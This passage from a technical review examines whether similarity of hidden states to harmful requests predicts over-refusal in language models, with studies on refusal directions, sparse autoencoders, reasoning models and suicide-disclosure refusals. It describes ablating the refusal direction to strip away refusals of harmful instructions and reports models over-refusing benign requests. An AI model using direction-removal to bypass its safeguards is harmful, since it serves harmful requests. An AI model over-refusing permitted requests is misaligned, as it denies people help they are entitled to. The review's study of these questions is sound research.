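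Unlike distance, cosine therefore depends on where the origin is. If we subtract the midpoint of the centroids, (2, 1), from all three points, the distances stay the same but the cosines become 0.10 and −0.10, and the request is nearer the harmful group by both measures. If we instead add 10 to each point's second coordinate, the cosines become 0.984 and 0.986. A component that all hidden states share can push every cosine so close to 1 that they differ only in the third decimal place. Anyone who uses cosine should say whether they subtracted an average first, and which one.

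This request lies nearer the harmful group by distance but nearer the benign group by cosine, so a researcher who picks the measure after seeing the model's response can make either a refusal or an answer fit the hypothesis. Researchers should therefore choose the token, layer, reference groups and formula before comparing the scores with the model's responses, and report any other combinations in a separate, exploratory analysis.

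### How Arditi and colleagues built the refusal direction

The best-known direction in this field is a difference between two averages. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. At every layer and every template token after the instruction, they subtracted the average hidden state of the harmless instructions from that of the harmful ones, which gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token.

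They then tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind. To avoid generating full responses, they estimated the chance of refusal from the probability of the few tokens that usually begin each model's refusals. They considered a candidate only if adding it to the hidden states made the model more likely than not to refuse harmless instructions, and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions. Of these, they chose the one whose removal most reduced refusals of harmful instructions. In nine of the 13 models, the chosen candidate came from the last template token.

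Across the 13 models, removing this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones.

#### Why the direction is ambiguous

Despite its name, the refusal direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless instructions. The model usually refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones, so the groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal. Arditi and colleagues also filtered out validation and test instructions that could have separated the two, namely harmful ones that the model was likely to answer and harmless ones that it was likely to refuse. They acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

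A small model makes the problem clearer. Suppose that harmfulness adds a list of numbers u to a request's average hidden state and that an upcoming refusal adds v. If the model refuses a share p of harmful requests and a share q of benign ones, then

μ_H − μ_B = u + (p − q)v.

For a model that makes no errors, this is u + v, and more data from the same model could not separate u from v. The mixture also varies between models. At the refusal rates reported in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the same method would give u + 0.82v for Llama-3.1-8B and u + 0.37v for Mistral-7B. Real hidden states may not be simple sums like these, but a "refusal direction" could still have a much larger refusal component in one model than in another.

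If the direction contains a lot of v, a benign request that the model is about to refuse will have a high projection for that reason alone. The score would then predict over-refusal by detecting the upcoming refusal, even if the request had little in common with harmful ones.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

In the small model, the way to isolate v is to compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, use errors in a similar way. They build one cluster from harmful requests that the model refuses and another from harmless requests that it answers. Then they check which cluster the model's errors fall nearer to. Their score is

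s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful cluster) − cos(h, answered harmless cluster),

averaged over the middle layers.

The result depends on which token's hidden state is compared. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answers lie nearer the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refuses lie nearer the harmless one. At the last template token the pattern reverses, and requests are grouped by whether the model is about to refuse them. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring tokens, but the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of error were grouped by harmfulness in all the models they studied (from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families). They had chosen these two positions after noticing that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request were missing.

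At the token that best reflects harmfulness, over-refused requests tend to lie on the harmless side. This is a problem for the similarity hypothesis, but the hypothesis could still hold if over-refused requests lie closer to the harmful side than other benign requests do. For example, if all over-refused requests score −0.1 and all other benign requests score −0.3, they are all on the harmless side, but the score still predicts over-refusal with an AUROC of 1.0.

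#### The reply inversion test

Clustering can't show what the last template token represents, because the model may sometimes change its assessment between the two tokens and judge a benign request harmful by the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which a judgement of harm and a refusal call for different words. They add a question to the prompt asking whether the request could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, the normal answer is "No".

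Zhao and colleagues then add one of the two directions to the hidden states. Adding the harmfulness direction, which they take from the last instruction token, changes the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally leaves the answer at "No", although it makes the model refuse ordinary requests. For a request about making a bomb, the normal answer is "Certainly". They report that either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes this answer to "No".

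This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence about what the refusal direction represents, because answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The refusal direction may simply make negative words more likely, which would produce "I'm sorry, but no" in one setting and a plain "No" in the other.

The harmfulness half of the test has also had mixed results elsewhere. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter Llama run that matched steering strength and included a random direction for comparison, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies.

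#### How far apart the directions are

In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine of only about 0.1. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* extends the measurement to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and finds a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness reading at the instruction token and the refusal reading at a later token. A request can therefore score high on one and low on the other.

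The cosine is low partly because the two directions are read at different tokens. A model could represent the same property along different directions at different tokens, so even two readings of harmfulness could have a low cosine. The same work also shows how much the choice of groups matters. When it builds both directions at the instruction token from overlapping groups of requests, their cosine is 0.977, as we would expect if nearly all the harmful examples were also refused. Inside the model's written reasoning, where the directions are less entangled, the cosine is 0.49. We therefore can't judge how separate harmfulness and refusal are in a model from a single cosine. The reply inversion test is better evidence because it changes the model's behaviour.

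Sparse autoencoders also separate harmfulness from refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use them to break hidden states into thousands of features, each active on only some inputs. They find one set of features for specific harms and another that is common to refusals across seven categories of harm. Suppressing the harm features cut the activity of the refusal features by about half in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, while suppressing random features cut it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This suggests that harmfulness and refusal are separate stages with a causal link between them. If so, a model might refuse a benign request because it registers as harmful, or the request might trigger a refusal without registering as harmful. Similarity to harmful requests at the last instruction token could predict the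 first kind of over-refusal but would probably miss the second.

#### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues use the clusters at the last instruction token to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request as harmful if its hidden state falls in the cluster of refused harmful requests. Latent Guard doesn't require a second model, and because it doesn't rely on the model's decision to refuse, it can flag some harmful requests that the model goes on to answer. Overall, it performs about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

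The harmfulness reading barely changed when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. This stability is useful for detecting harmful requests but limits how well the score can predict refusal. If fine-tuning cut a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 5% while every score stayed the same, a threshold that had predicted refusals accurately would now wrongly predict refusal for most harmful requests. A developer would have to measure the relationship between score and refusal again after each round of training.

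### More than one refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for one effective direction per model and found it, but that does not rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, search for directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They start from a random direction and adjust it repeatedly, so that adding it causes refusals, removing it prevents them and harmless responses otherwise change as little as possible. They find whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. Every direction in a cone has the form

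λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

where b₁ to b_N are at right angles to each other.

A single projection can therefore miss part of what drives refusal. A request might have a projection of 0 on b₁ and 3 on b₂, and a score based only on b₁ would give it a low chance of refusal. The obvious remedy is to record a projection for each direction and train a small probe on the results. A probe trained on five numbers per request is far less likely to overfit than one trained on 4,096, though it still needs examples of both refused and answered requests.

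Even when two directions are at right angles, removing one at an early layer may change how far later hidden states lie along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected throughout the model. They find several refusal directions that pass it, which suggests that models have more than one mechanism for refusal. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* uses a method that needs less compute and also concludes that a single direction is not enough for larger models.

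Different directions may also produce different kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies four directions that produce refusals in different styles. If ordinary over-refusals also depend on these directions, a score built from only one might predict some over-refusals well and others badly.

None of this shows that a multi-directional score will predict better. A direction can cause refusals when an experimenter adds it to the hidden states but hardly vary among ordinary requests, which makes it useless for prediction. The opposite can also happen. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* finds separate directions in GPT-OSS-120B for harmfulness, for refusal and for a mismatch between the prompt and the written reasoning. The refusal direction separates requests best of the three, but its effects on behaviour are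 unreliable. Tests of whether a direction predicts refusal therefore need to be separate from tests of whether it controls refusal.

### Models that reason before they answer

Methods that read hidden states at the end of the prompt all assume that the model has mostly settled on a response by then. This is plausible for a model whose next token is the first word of its response. But a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which may run to hundreds of tokens, and it could decide to refuse at any point in it.

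*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tests whether models decide how to respond before they begin to reason, using 2,446 harmful and borderline requests. For each request, each of four open models writes five separate chains of thought and then five responses from each chain, for up to 25 responses. A judge scores every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full, specific answer. If a model always decided beforehand, its responses to a request would vary about as much within one chain of thought as across all five.

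| Model | Average spread across all responses to a request | Average spread within one chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain of thought cuts the standard deviation of the scores by about half in the two DeepSeek models and almost eliminates it in GPT-OSS. For one request, which asks for instruction in identity theft, three of the Llama model's five chains of thought led to a refusal every time, and the other two led to a full answer every time. The hidden state at the end of the prompt was the same in every case, so no score based on it could separate the refusals from the answers. At best, such a score could have predicted a refusal rate of 60%.

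Small differences in the reasoning can change whether a model refuses. When Yamaguchi and colleagues made the Llama model begin with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", it refused in all 15 attempts. When it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", it almost always gave a full answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision whether to refuse developed more gradually over the chain of thought. They selected the requests in both cases because the reasoning made a large difference, so these findings don't show how a typical refusal comes about.

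*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) also finds that refusal in a distilled reasoning model depends on the written reasoning as well as on a direction in the hidden states. In one test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, GPT-OSS-20B refused all seven benign requests when its reasoning began with an analysis that made them look bad. When the reasoning began by excusing harmful requests, the model answered six of ten that it normally refused. These are small samples from one model, but they show that the state at the end of the prompt does not always determine whether the model refuses.

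A score computed from the hidden state at the end of the prompt could still, in principle, predict the outcome, because GPT-OSS-20B's response to most requests hardly changes from one chain of thought to the next (the average spread is only 0.045). This doesn't prove that the model decides early, since different chains could all lead to the same decision.

Reading hidden states during the reasoning would capture decisions the model makes after the prompt, and Yamaguchi and colleagues build one version of their refusal direction by averaging over the whole chain of thought. But later hidden states have less to do with similarity between requests. In one example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, GPT-OSS writes "Must refuse" shortly before refusing. A score taken after those words would predict the refusal almost perfectly, but so would searching the text for them. For reasoning models, the better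 test of the similarity hypothesis is how well a score taken at the end of the prompt predicts the share of refusals across several chains of thought.

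## Testing whether similarity to harmful requests predicts over-refusal

A researcher can test the over-refusal prediction by collecting borderline requests, recording which ones a model refuses, and checking whether the refused requests lie closer to harmful requests than the answered ones. Many published experiments compare borderline requests as a group with everyday requests, which is easier. Only a few compare refused requests with answered ones.

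### Pictures and group averages

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* compares 100 harmful requests, 100 everyday ones and 100 borderline ones in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. At each layer, the researchers trained two kinds of probe, a support vector machine and a small neural network, to tell harmful requests from everyday ones from the last token's hidden state. Both kinds did this well in all three models. They also classed most of the borderline requests as harmful. The results were the same with 1,000 requests per group.

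Borderline requests also had a higher average cosine similarity to harmful requests than everyday requests did. The gap between everyday and harmful requests was almost absent in the earliest layers and grew rapidly from the middle layers on, so a test at an early layer could easily miss an effect. In Llama-3-8B, the experimenters also converted each layer's hidden state into the words it made most likely. Everyday requests produced words such as "sure" and "glad", harmful ones produced "sorry" and "unfortunately", and borderline ones produced some of each.

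These results do not show that similarity predicts refusal, because the experimenters did not separate the borderline requests each model refused from those it answered. The models answer many such requests. Before any extra training, Llama refused 65.2% of OR-Bench's hard subset, Qwen 18.8% and Mistral 14.5%. If the 100 borderline requests resembled that subset, Mistral would answer about 85 of them, including many that its own probes class as harmful. If the 15 refused requests and the 85 answered ones were all equally similar to harmful requests, the borderline group would still have a higher average similarity than the everyday group, but similarity could not be used to identify the 15 refused requests.

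In all three models, the probes put borderline requests on the harmful side of the boundary, yet Llama refuses more than four times as many of them as Mistral. Being on that side is therefore not enough to cause a refusal.

The probes may also have learned to detect alarming subjects rather than harm. The harmful requests came from WildJailbreak, a safety-training dataset, and the everyday ones from Alpaca, so a probe could separate them by subject alone. OR-Bench's borderline requests started out as harmful requests and keep much of their subject matter. A probe that detects alarming subjects would class them as harmful too.

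#### Boundary maps

Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, plotted the same three kinds of request. They took the final token's hidden state at the last layer and reduced it to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the plots, harmful and everyday requests form separate clusters, and requests from OR-Bench's hard subset often lie near the border between them, which Pan and colleagues call the safety decision boundary.

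A two-dimensional projection can make requests look closer than they are. In the experiment with the probes, two dimensions captured only 47% of the variation between requests in the last layer of Llama-3-8B, so two groups that overlap in the projection could be well apart in the other dimensions. The last layer is also a doubtful place to look for similarity between requests. If the model is about to write "I cannot" in response to both a harmful request and a borderline one, their hidden states may be close for that reason.

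One of the maps comes closer to a real test. Pan and colleagues plotted OR-Bench's full set of 80,000 requests together with its hard subset, in both LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Requests from the full set, which models rarely refuse, lay close to everyday requests, while those from the hard subset lay closer to harmful ones. Both sets came from the same rewriting process, so differences in style are a less likely explanation for the gap. But requests were included in the hard subset because at least three large models refused them, and those models may not include the one being plotted. The hard subset probably also contains a larger share of truly harmful requests, which would place it closer to the harmful cluster even if similarity didn't predict over-refusal.

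Other groupings give a different picture. When Maskey and colleagues group requests by task, over-refused requests stay inside the clusters of their benign tasks.

### Selecting requests by their position

Pan and colleagues went on to use the maps to find new over-refusals. Their method, called RASS, starts with a large pool of borderline requests that a model wrote by softening harmful ones. From this pool they took 120 anchors per language, which are benign requests that several models refused. They then computed a direction on the map,

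v = average of the refused benign anchors − average of the harmful anchors,

and scored every other request in the pool by the cosine between v and the line from the harmful anchors to that request. For each language and category of harm, they kept the 100 requests with the highest scores. The final test set merges the requests chosen for several models.

The table gives the refusal rates on the English requests.

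| Model | Whole pool | Requests selected by position |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 6.0% | 61.3% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 5.7% | 32.8% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 5.6% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 1.5% | 4.3% |

For LLaMA2-7B this is a tenfold increase, which would save a developer a lot of testing. All eight models refused the selected requests more often than the pool as a whole, so the position of a request's hidden state does help predict whether a model will refuse it. For DeepSeek-R1 8B, however, the gain is too small to be very useful. This may be partly because the DeepSeek models reason in writing before they answer, though Pan and colleagues did not test this. The method was also much less effective in other languages. LLaMA2-13B's refusal rate stayed at 3% in Italian and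 rose only from 5% to 6% in Chinese.

The RASS score, however, depends only on the direction in which a request lies from the harmful anchors, not on its distance from them, so it doesn't measure closeness to harmful requests. It is highest when a request lies in the same direction as benign requests that models already refuse. For example, if the harmful anchors average (4, 0) and the refused benign ones average (2, 2), then requests at (3, 1) and (0, 4) both get the maximum score of 1, even though the second is four times as far from the harmful average.

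That makes the task easier. The models whose refusals defined the anchors included all three LLaMA2 models, which then showed the largest increases. Each harmful request also produced five rewrites, so removing an anchor from the pool may have left other rewrites of the same request in it. Some of the selected requests could therefore be close variants of requests that LLaMA2 had already refused. This wouldn't matter to a developer who only wants to find more over-refusals, but testing whether resemblance to harmful requests predicts over-refusal would require the same test with a score based only on harmful requests.

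### Taking the harm out of training requests

If refusals spread from harmful training requests to similar benign ones, then moving a benign request further from the training data should make refusal less likely. Xue and colleagues tested this by changing the distance themselves. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep everything else, and they kept the result only if GPT-4o was willing to answer it. This gave about 250 benign requests, the "refusal triggers" of their theory. GPT-4o then rewrote each one at three levels:

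- Level 1 keeps every entity, event and action but may use different words.
- Level 2 may drop one of them.
- Level 3 may drop any number, and produces a very different request.

For the request about breaking into a filing cabinet, the benign remainder is how to get documents out of the cabinet legally and securely. By level 3, the request no longer mentions the cabinet and is about safely obtaining documents from an office.

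Xue and colleagues then trained two models on a mixture of harmful requests with refusals and everyday requests with helpful answers, giving the refusals a weight of 0.2. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a version of Llama 3 that had no safety training. For Llama 2 they used prefilled SFT, in which each refusal in the training data follows a few words of apparent agreement, so that the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply.

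| Requests | Llama 3, before training | Llama 3, after SFT | Llama 2, before training | Llama 2, after prefilled SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign remainder | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Refusals fall as the requests move away from the training data, as the hypothesis predicts. Some of the fall isn't due to the new training, because Llama 2 already refused level 3 requests much less often beforehand. Subtracting the earlier rates gives a better estimate of the training's effect. In Llama 3, training added 68 percentage points to the refusal rate for the benign remainders and 43 points for level 3. In Llama 2, it added 45 and 29 points. The effect of training therefore weakens with distance, by a little over a third in both models.

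After training, the models refused level 1 requests, which reword the originals without changing their content, at nearly the same rate as the originals. This counts against the idea that the models had simply memorised particular phrasings. They may still have been reacting to key nouns, since a level 1 rewrite of the filing cabinet request still mentions a filing cabinet.

The requests at level 3 are also vaguer, which weakens the experiment. They contain fewer details that could trigger a refusal, whether or not those details appeared in the model's training data. A useful control would be benign requests with matching levels of detail, built from harmful requests that were not in the training set. If refusals fell as much from level to level for those requests, vagueness would be the better explanation.

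The mix of training data also affects how well similarity can predict refusals. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 only on harmful requests and refusals, it refused every benign remainder and 96% of the level 3 requests. If a model refuses nearly every request, similarity can hardly predict which ones it will refuse. Refusal rates varied more in Llama 2 after prefilled training on refusals alone, at 95% for the benign remainders and 62% for the level 3 requests.

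#### Refused and answered requests in hidden-state space

The levels describe changes to the text, and the table doesn't give hidden-state distances to match its refusal rates. Xue and colleagues measured hidden states in a separate test, in which they gave ordinary requests from the Koala dialogue dataset to the Llama 2 model with prefilled training on refusals alone. For each request, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 benign remainders with the most similar hidden states, using the cosine similarity at the last token, averaged over layers 15 and up. On average, the requests the model refused were more similar to these neighbours than the ones it answered were.

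This is the right kind of comparison because the requests are all benign and from one collection, and the labels come from the model under study. The benign remainders contain no explicit harm, so the result fits the claim that refusals spread through the harmless parts of training requests.

But Xue and colleagues report only the average similarity of each group, and averages can differ even if the score is nearly useless for single requests. If similarity follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, then

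AUROC = Φ(δ / √2),

where δ is the gap between the averages in standard deviations and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. A gap of 1 gives 0.76, and a gap of 2 gives 0.92. With enough requests, all three would look like clear differences on a chart of averages.

The refusal labels are also rough, because they come from a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

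### Refusals of people who disclose suicidal thoughts

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, provide the best test of prediction so far, although their subject is mental health support. They gave language models social media posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. People who write such posts usually want support, not help with anything harmful, so a refusal to engage is generally an over-refusal. A few posts might also ask about methods, where a partial refusal would be reasonable.

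Of the posts, 1,504 came from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from the SH-Detection dataset and 243 from X. A judge model sorted the responses. An explicit refusal is a statement that the model can't help, even if a hotline number follows. The broader category of any refusal also includes responses that only refer the person to someone else, and generic sympathy that could apply to almost any post.

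Goel and colleagues then used Arditi and colleagues' method to build a direction from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions. They removed the instructions that mentioned suicide or self-harm, so the direction could not simply detect that subject. For each post, they projected the final prompt token's hidden state at each model's middle layer onto this direction. Always using the middle layer avoids inflating the results by trying many layers and reporting the best one.

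| Model and posts | Explicit refusals | AUROC | Any refusal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Reddit | 139 | 0.90 | 323 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4-mini, SH-Detection | 213 | 0.85 | 313 | 0.77 |
| Phi-4-mini, X | 47 | 0.73 | 69 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Reddit | 83 | 0.93 | 194 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SH-Detection | 92 | 0.88 | 142 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, X | 33 | 0.88 | 46 | 0.84 |

These scores are high for a direction built without data on the subject being tested. All the posts in a row come from one dataset, so differences between datasets can't explain the scores. Most rows also have enough refusals for a fairly precise estimate.

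An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many mistakes when refusals are rare. Phi-4-mini explicitly refused 139 of the Reddit posts and answered about 1,200. If the scores for refused and answered posts are again assumed to follow bell curves with equal spread, a cutoff low enough to catch 80% of the refusals would flag about 110 refused posts and about 200 answered ones. This would be useful to a developer looking for over-refusals to study, since more than a third of the flagged posts would be refusals, compared with a tenth of all posts, but it would be a poor basis for deciding about any single post.

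The other four models refused too rarely for a full test. Gemma-3-27B had an AUROC of 0.94 for 23 explicit refusals on SH-Detection. GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.83 for its 22 refusals on Reddit but 0.49, no better than guessing, for 20 refusals on SH-Detection. The standard error formula for AUROC gives a margin of about ±0.13 on the 0.49, so chance would not easily explain the drop between the two collections. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, and only three of its 22 refusals on Reddit were explicit.

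#### How stable the refusals are

In a later experiment, Goel and colleagues took every post that Phi-4-mini or Llama had refused in some way, added equal numbers of answered posts, and generated the responses again without changing the models. Each model had refused half of the posts in its set the first time, but the second time Phi-4-mini refused only 35% of its Reddit set and Llama only 34%. At least 95 of the 323 posts that Phi-4-mini had refused were not refused again.

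Some of this could be noise in the judge's labels, but either way a single response is an unreliable label for a post. Even a score that predicted each post's refusal rate perfectly would get an AUROC below 1.0 against such labels, so the figures in the table may understate how well the direction predicts a model's tendency to refuse.

#### Removing the direction

A direction can predict refusals without helping to cause them, so Goel and colleagues removed the direction from the hidden states at every layer and compared the effect with that of removing a random direction.

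On ordinary harmful instructions, removing the refusal direction cut Phi-4-mini's refusal rate from 95% to 12% and Llama's from 87% to 2%, while removing the random direction left them at 94% and 89%. The results for suicide disclosures were similar. Removing the refusal direction cut Phi-4-mini's explicit refusals from 20–31% of posts, depending on the collection, to at most 0.7%, and Llama's refusals of any kind from 30–39% to at most 0.7%. Removing the random direction left the rates at 17–29% for Phi-4-mini and 29–35% for Llama. So the same direction drives both refusals of harmful instructions and explicit refusals of people in distress.

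These controls apply only to the removal experiment. Goel and colleagues do not report how well random directions predict refusals, and that baseline need not be an AUROC of 0.5. At the end of the prompt, hidden states in some models vary along only about ten dimensions. If ten dimensions mattered equally and the best possible direction had an AUROC of 0.93, a typical random direction would score about 0.68, or 0.32 if it pointed the other way. The results for Llama are well above this, but the 0.68 for Phi-4-mini's refusals of posts from X is about what a random direction could score under these assumptions.

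Removing the direction from Phi-4-mini almost eliminated explicit refusals, but 19% of the Reddit responses were still refusals in the broader sense, offering only a referral or generic sympathy. The direction seems to affect these responses much less, which would also explain why Phi-4-mini's AUROC on Reddit falls from 0.90 for explicit refusals to 0.74 for any refusal. A test that counts only explicit refusals, such as "I can't help with that", will therefore make similarity look like a better predictor of over-refusal than one that counts every failure to engage.

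#### What the direction measures

The main doubt about this experiment is whether the direction measures resemblance to harmful requests, since directions built this way mix harmfulness with refusal. Goel and colleagues read the hidden states at the last token before the response, where work by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the states encode refusal more strongly than harmfulness. So a disclosure could score high because it resembles a harmful instruction in some way, or because the model is about to refuse it for another reason. Goel and colleagues accept that their results don't show that models interpret the disclosures as harmful requests.

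A cleaner test would take the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's own text and check whether it also ranks refused posts above answered ones. If so, that would support the similarity hypothesis. If only the direction from the later token worked, the score would still help find over-refusals but would not explain them.

#### Fewer refusals, but not safer replies

Goel and colleagues also had a judge check each response for 29 faults, such as missing signs of suicide risk or giving wrong information about sources of help. Removing the refusal direction increased the share of responses with at least one fault in five of six comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. On the Reddit posts, this share rose from 45% to 71% in Phi-4-mini and from 48% to 72% in Llama. The models also acknowledged the risk of suicide less often. Phi-4-mini did so in 38% of responses, down from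 50%.

Telling the models how to respond worked much better. Given labels describing the post and a protocol written with clinicians, Phi-4-mini refused 1.7% of the same Reddit set, and only 2.9% of its responses had a fault. The protocol also moved the hidden states away from refusal along the direction. When Goel and colleagues reversed that shift in Phi-4-mini but kept the protocol, refusals rose to 10.5%, though still only 3.7% of the responses had a fault. With an equally large shift in a random direction, refusals were 1.1%. In Llama, reversing the shift did not bring refusals back.

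The position along this direction therefore helps predict whether Phi-4-mini will reply, but it provides little information about the quality of the reply. If a developer used the score to find over-refusals and measured success only by counting the remaining refusals, they could make the model worse for the people who need it most.

### The same request with a distressed opening

In the experiments so far, refused and answered requests also differ in content. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) kept the content the same and changed only the mood. The researchers took 512 requests from four safety datasets, half of them benign, and added a short opening to each. The calm version might begin "I feel composed. My body feels settled," while in the matching distressed version the user feels overwhelmed and tense. Human and GPT-4o raters confirmed, on a sample of 64 pairs, that the opening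 did not change what the user wanted or whether the request was harmful.

The distressed openings increased refusals of benign requests from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B. In one case, when the user sounded calm, Qwen3-8B wrote a short story about a character who uses heroin, but when the user mentioned feeling anxious, it refused and recommended a health professional. The validation set has only 128 benign requests, so the increase in Llama comes from a handful of them, but the increase in Qwen is much larger.

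Miao and colleagues then trained probes on the hidden states to tell refused requests from answered ones, using only the calm versions, and took the best probe's weights as a refusal direction. On average, the distressed openings moved benign requests towards refusal along this direction in both models. Harmful requests did not move consistently either way.

This fits the findings on suicide disclosures, where signs of distress also go with refusals of people who have asked for nothing harmful. However, the match is only between averages. Miao and colleagues don't report whether the requests that moved furthest were the ones that switched from an answer to a refusal, and predicting refusals of single requests would require that information.

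#### How well the probes predict refusal

The probes themselves did extremely well, with AUROCs of 0.998 in Llama and 0.990 in Qwen on requests left out of their training. Half of those requests were harmful, which makes the task easier. Suppose that Llama refused all 128 harmful requests in the set and 22 of the 128 benign ones, which is about the rate in the validation set. A score that detected harm perfectly but knew nothing else would then get an AUROC of

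(128 × 1 + 22 × 0.5) / 150 ≈ 0.93.

On the same assumption, Llama's 0.998 requires the probe to also rank the 22 over-refusals above the answered benign requests with an AUROC of about 0.99. That would be a strong result for over-refusal, but it is indirect because it depends on an assumed split of the refusals and on the layer where the probe did best.

However, Miao and colleagues trained the probes on the refusals themselves and read the hidden state just before the first word of the response. The probes' success shows that the model's decision is visible by then, but it doesn't show that the refused requests resemble harmful ones. The probes did almost as well at the end of the user's turn, with AUROCs of 0.988 and 0.981, so most of the information was present before the markers that open the model's reply.

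#### Reversing the shift

If movement along the refusal direction caused the extra refusals, cancelling that movement should remove them. In Llama, cancelling the movement left the refusal rate unchanged at 21.4%, while a random change of similar size reduced it to 19.5%. In Qwen, cancelling the movement reduced the refusal rate from 22.9% to 18.8%, compared with 21.1% for the random change.

Miao and colleagues had more success with a group of 32 sparse autoencoder features that point in roughly the same direction as the probe. Reversing the average change the distressed opening caused in these features reduced refusals to 18.8% in Llama and 18.0% in Qwen, though most of the extra refusals in Qwen remained. Multiplying the reversal by 20 in Llama and by 10 in Qwen lowered refusals to 7.3% in both, but a reversal that large does far more than undo the opening's effect, so it provides little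 evidence about why the refusals occurred.

A single projection can thus rise with refusals without accounting for them. This might not matter for prediction as long as the two keep rising together, but a developer who relied on the projection could miss refusals caused by some other feature of the wording.

### Close paraphrases with opposite decisions

Requests that mean the same thing but get different treatment would be the hardest to explain with the similarity hypothesis. For example, a model might refuse 5% of a set of prompts. If it answered very similar wordings of 40% of the refused prompts, these contradictions would make up 2% of all the prompts.

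A score that puts paraphrases close together can't explain why the model refuses one and answers its neighbour. Such a score can still have a high AUROC. Suppose a model refuses 100 requests and answers 2,000, and that each refused request has five answered paraphrases with exactly the same score. Suppose also that the other 1,500 answered requests all score lower. The AUROC is then

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 ≈ 0.88,

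because a quarter of the answered requests are paraphrases that the score can't tell from the refused ones. But among the 600 requests with the highest scores, the model refuses only one in six. The score finds the right neighbourhoods and then has to guess.

Such contradictions would be less of a problem for the hypothesis if paraphrases with the same meaning had different hidden states. The distressed openings moved the hidden states towards refusal without changing the task, so a hidden-state score might separate some paraphrases that a comparison of meanings would not. Researchers could test this by calculating the score's AUROC within groups of paraphrases where the model refuses some and answers others. If a score predicts refusals across a whole dataset but its AUROC falls to 0.5 within these groups, developers could still use it to choose which subjects to test, but not to predict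 which wordings will fail.

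## Comparing types of request and whole models

A developer who only wants to know which tasks or subjects to test needs to predict over-refusal only for types of request. The distance between representations is good enough for this if over-refusal is most common in the types closest to harmful requests. Someone choosing between models wants to know whether those that separate harmful and benign requests widely make fewer errors. Many studies measure distances between groups, and many measure how often models err on each group, but very few compare the two.

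### Over-refusal by task

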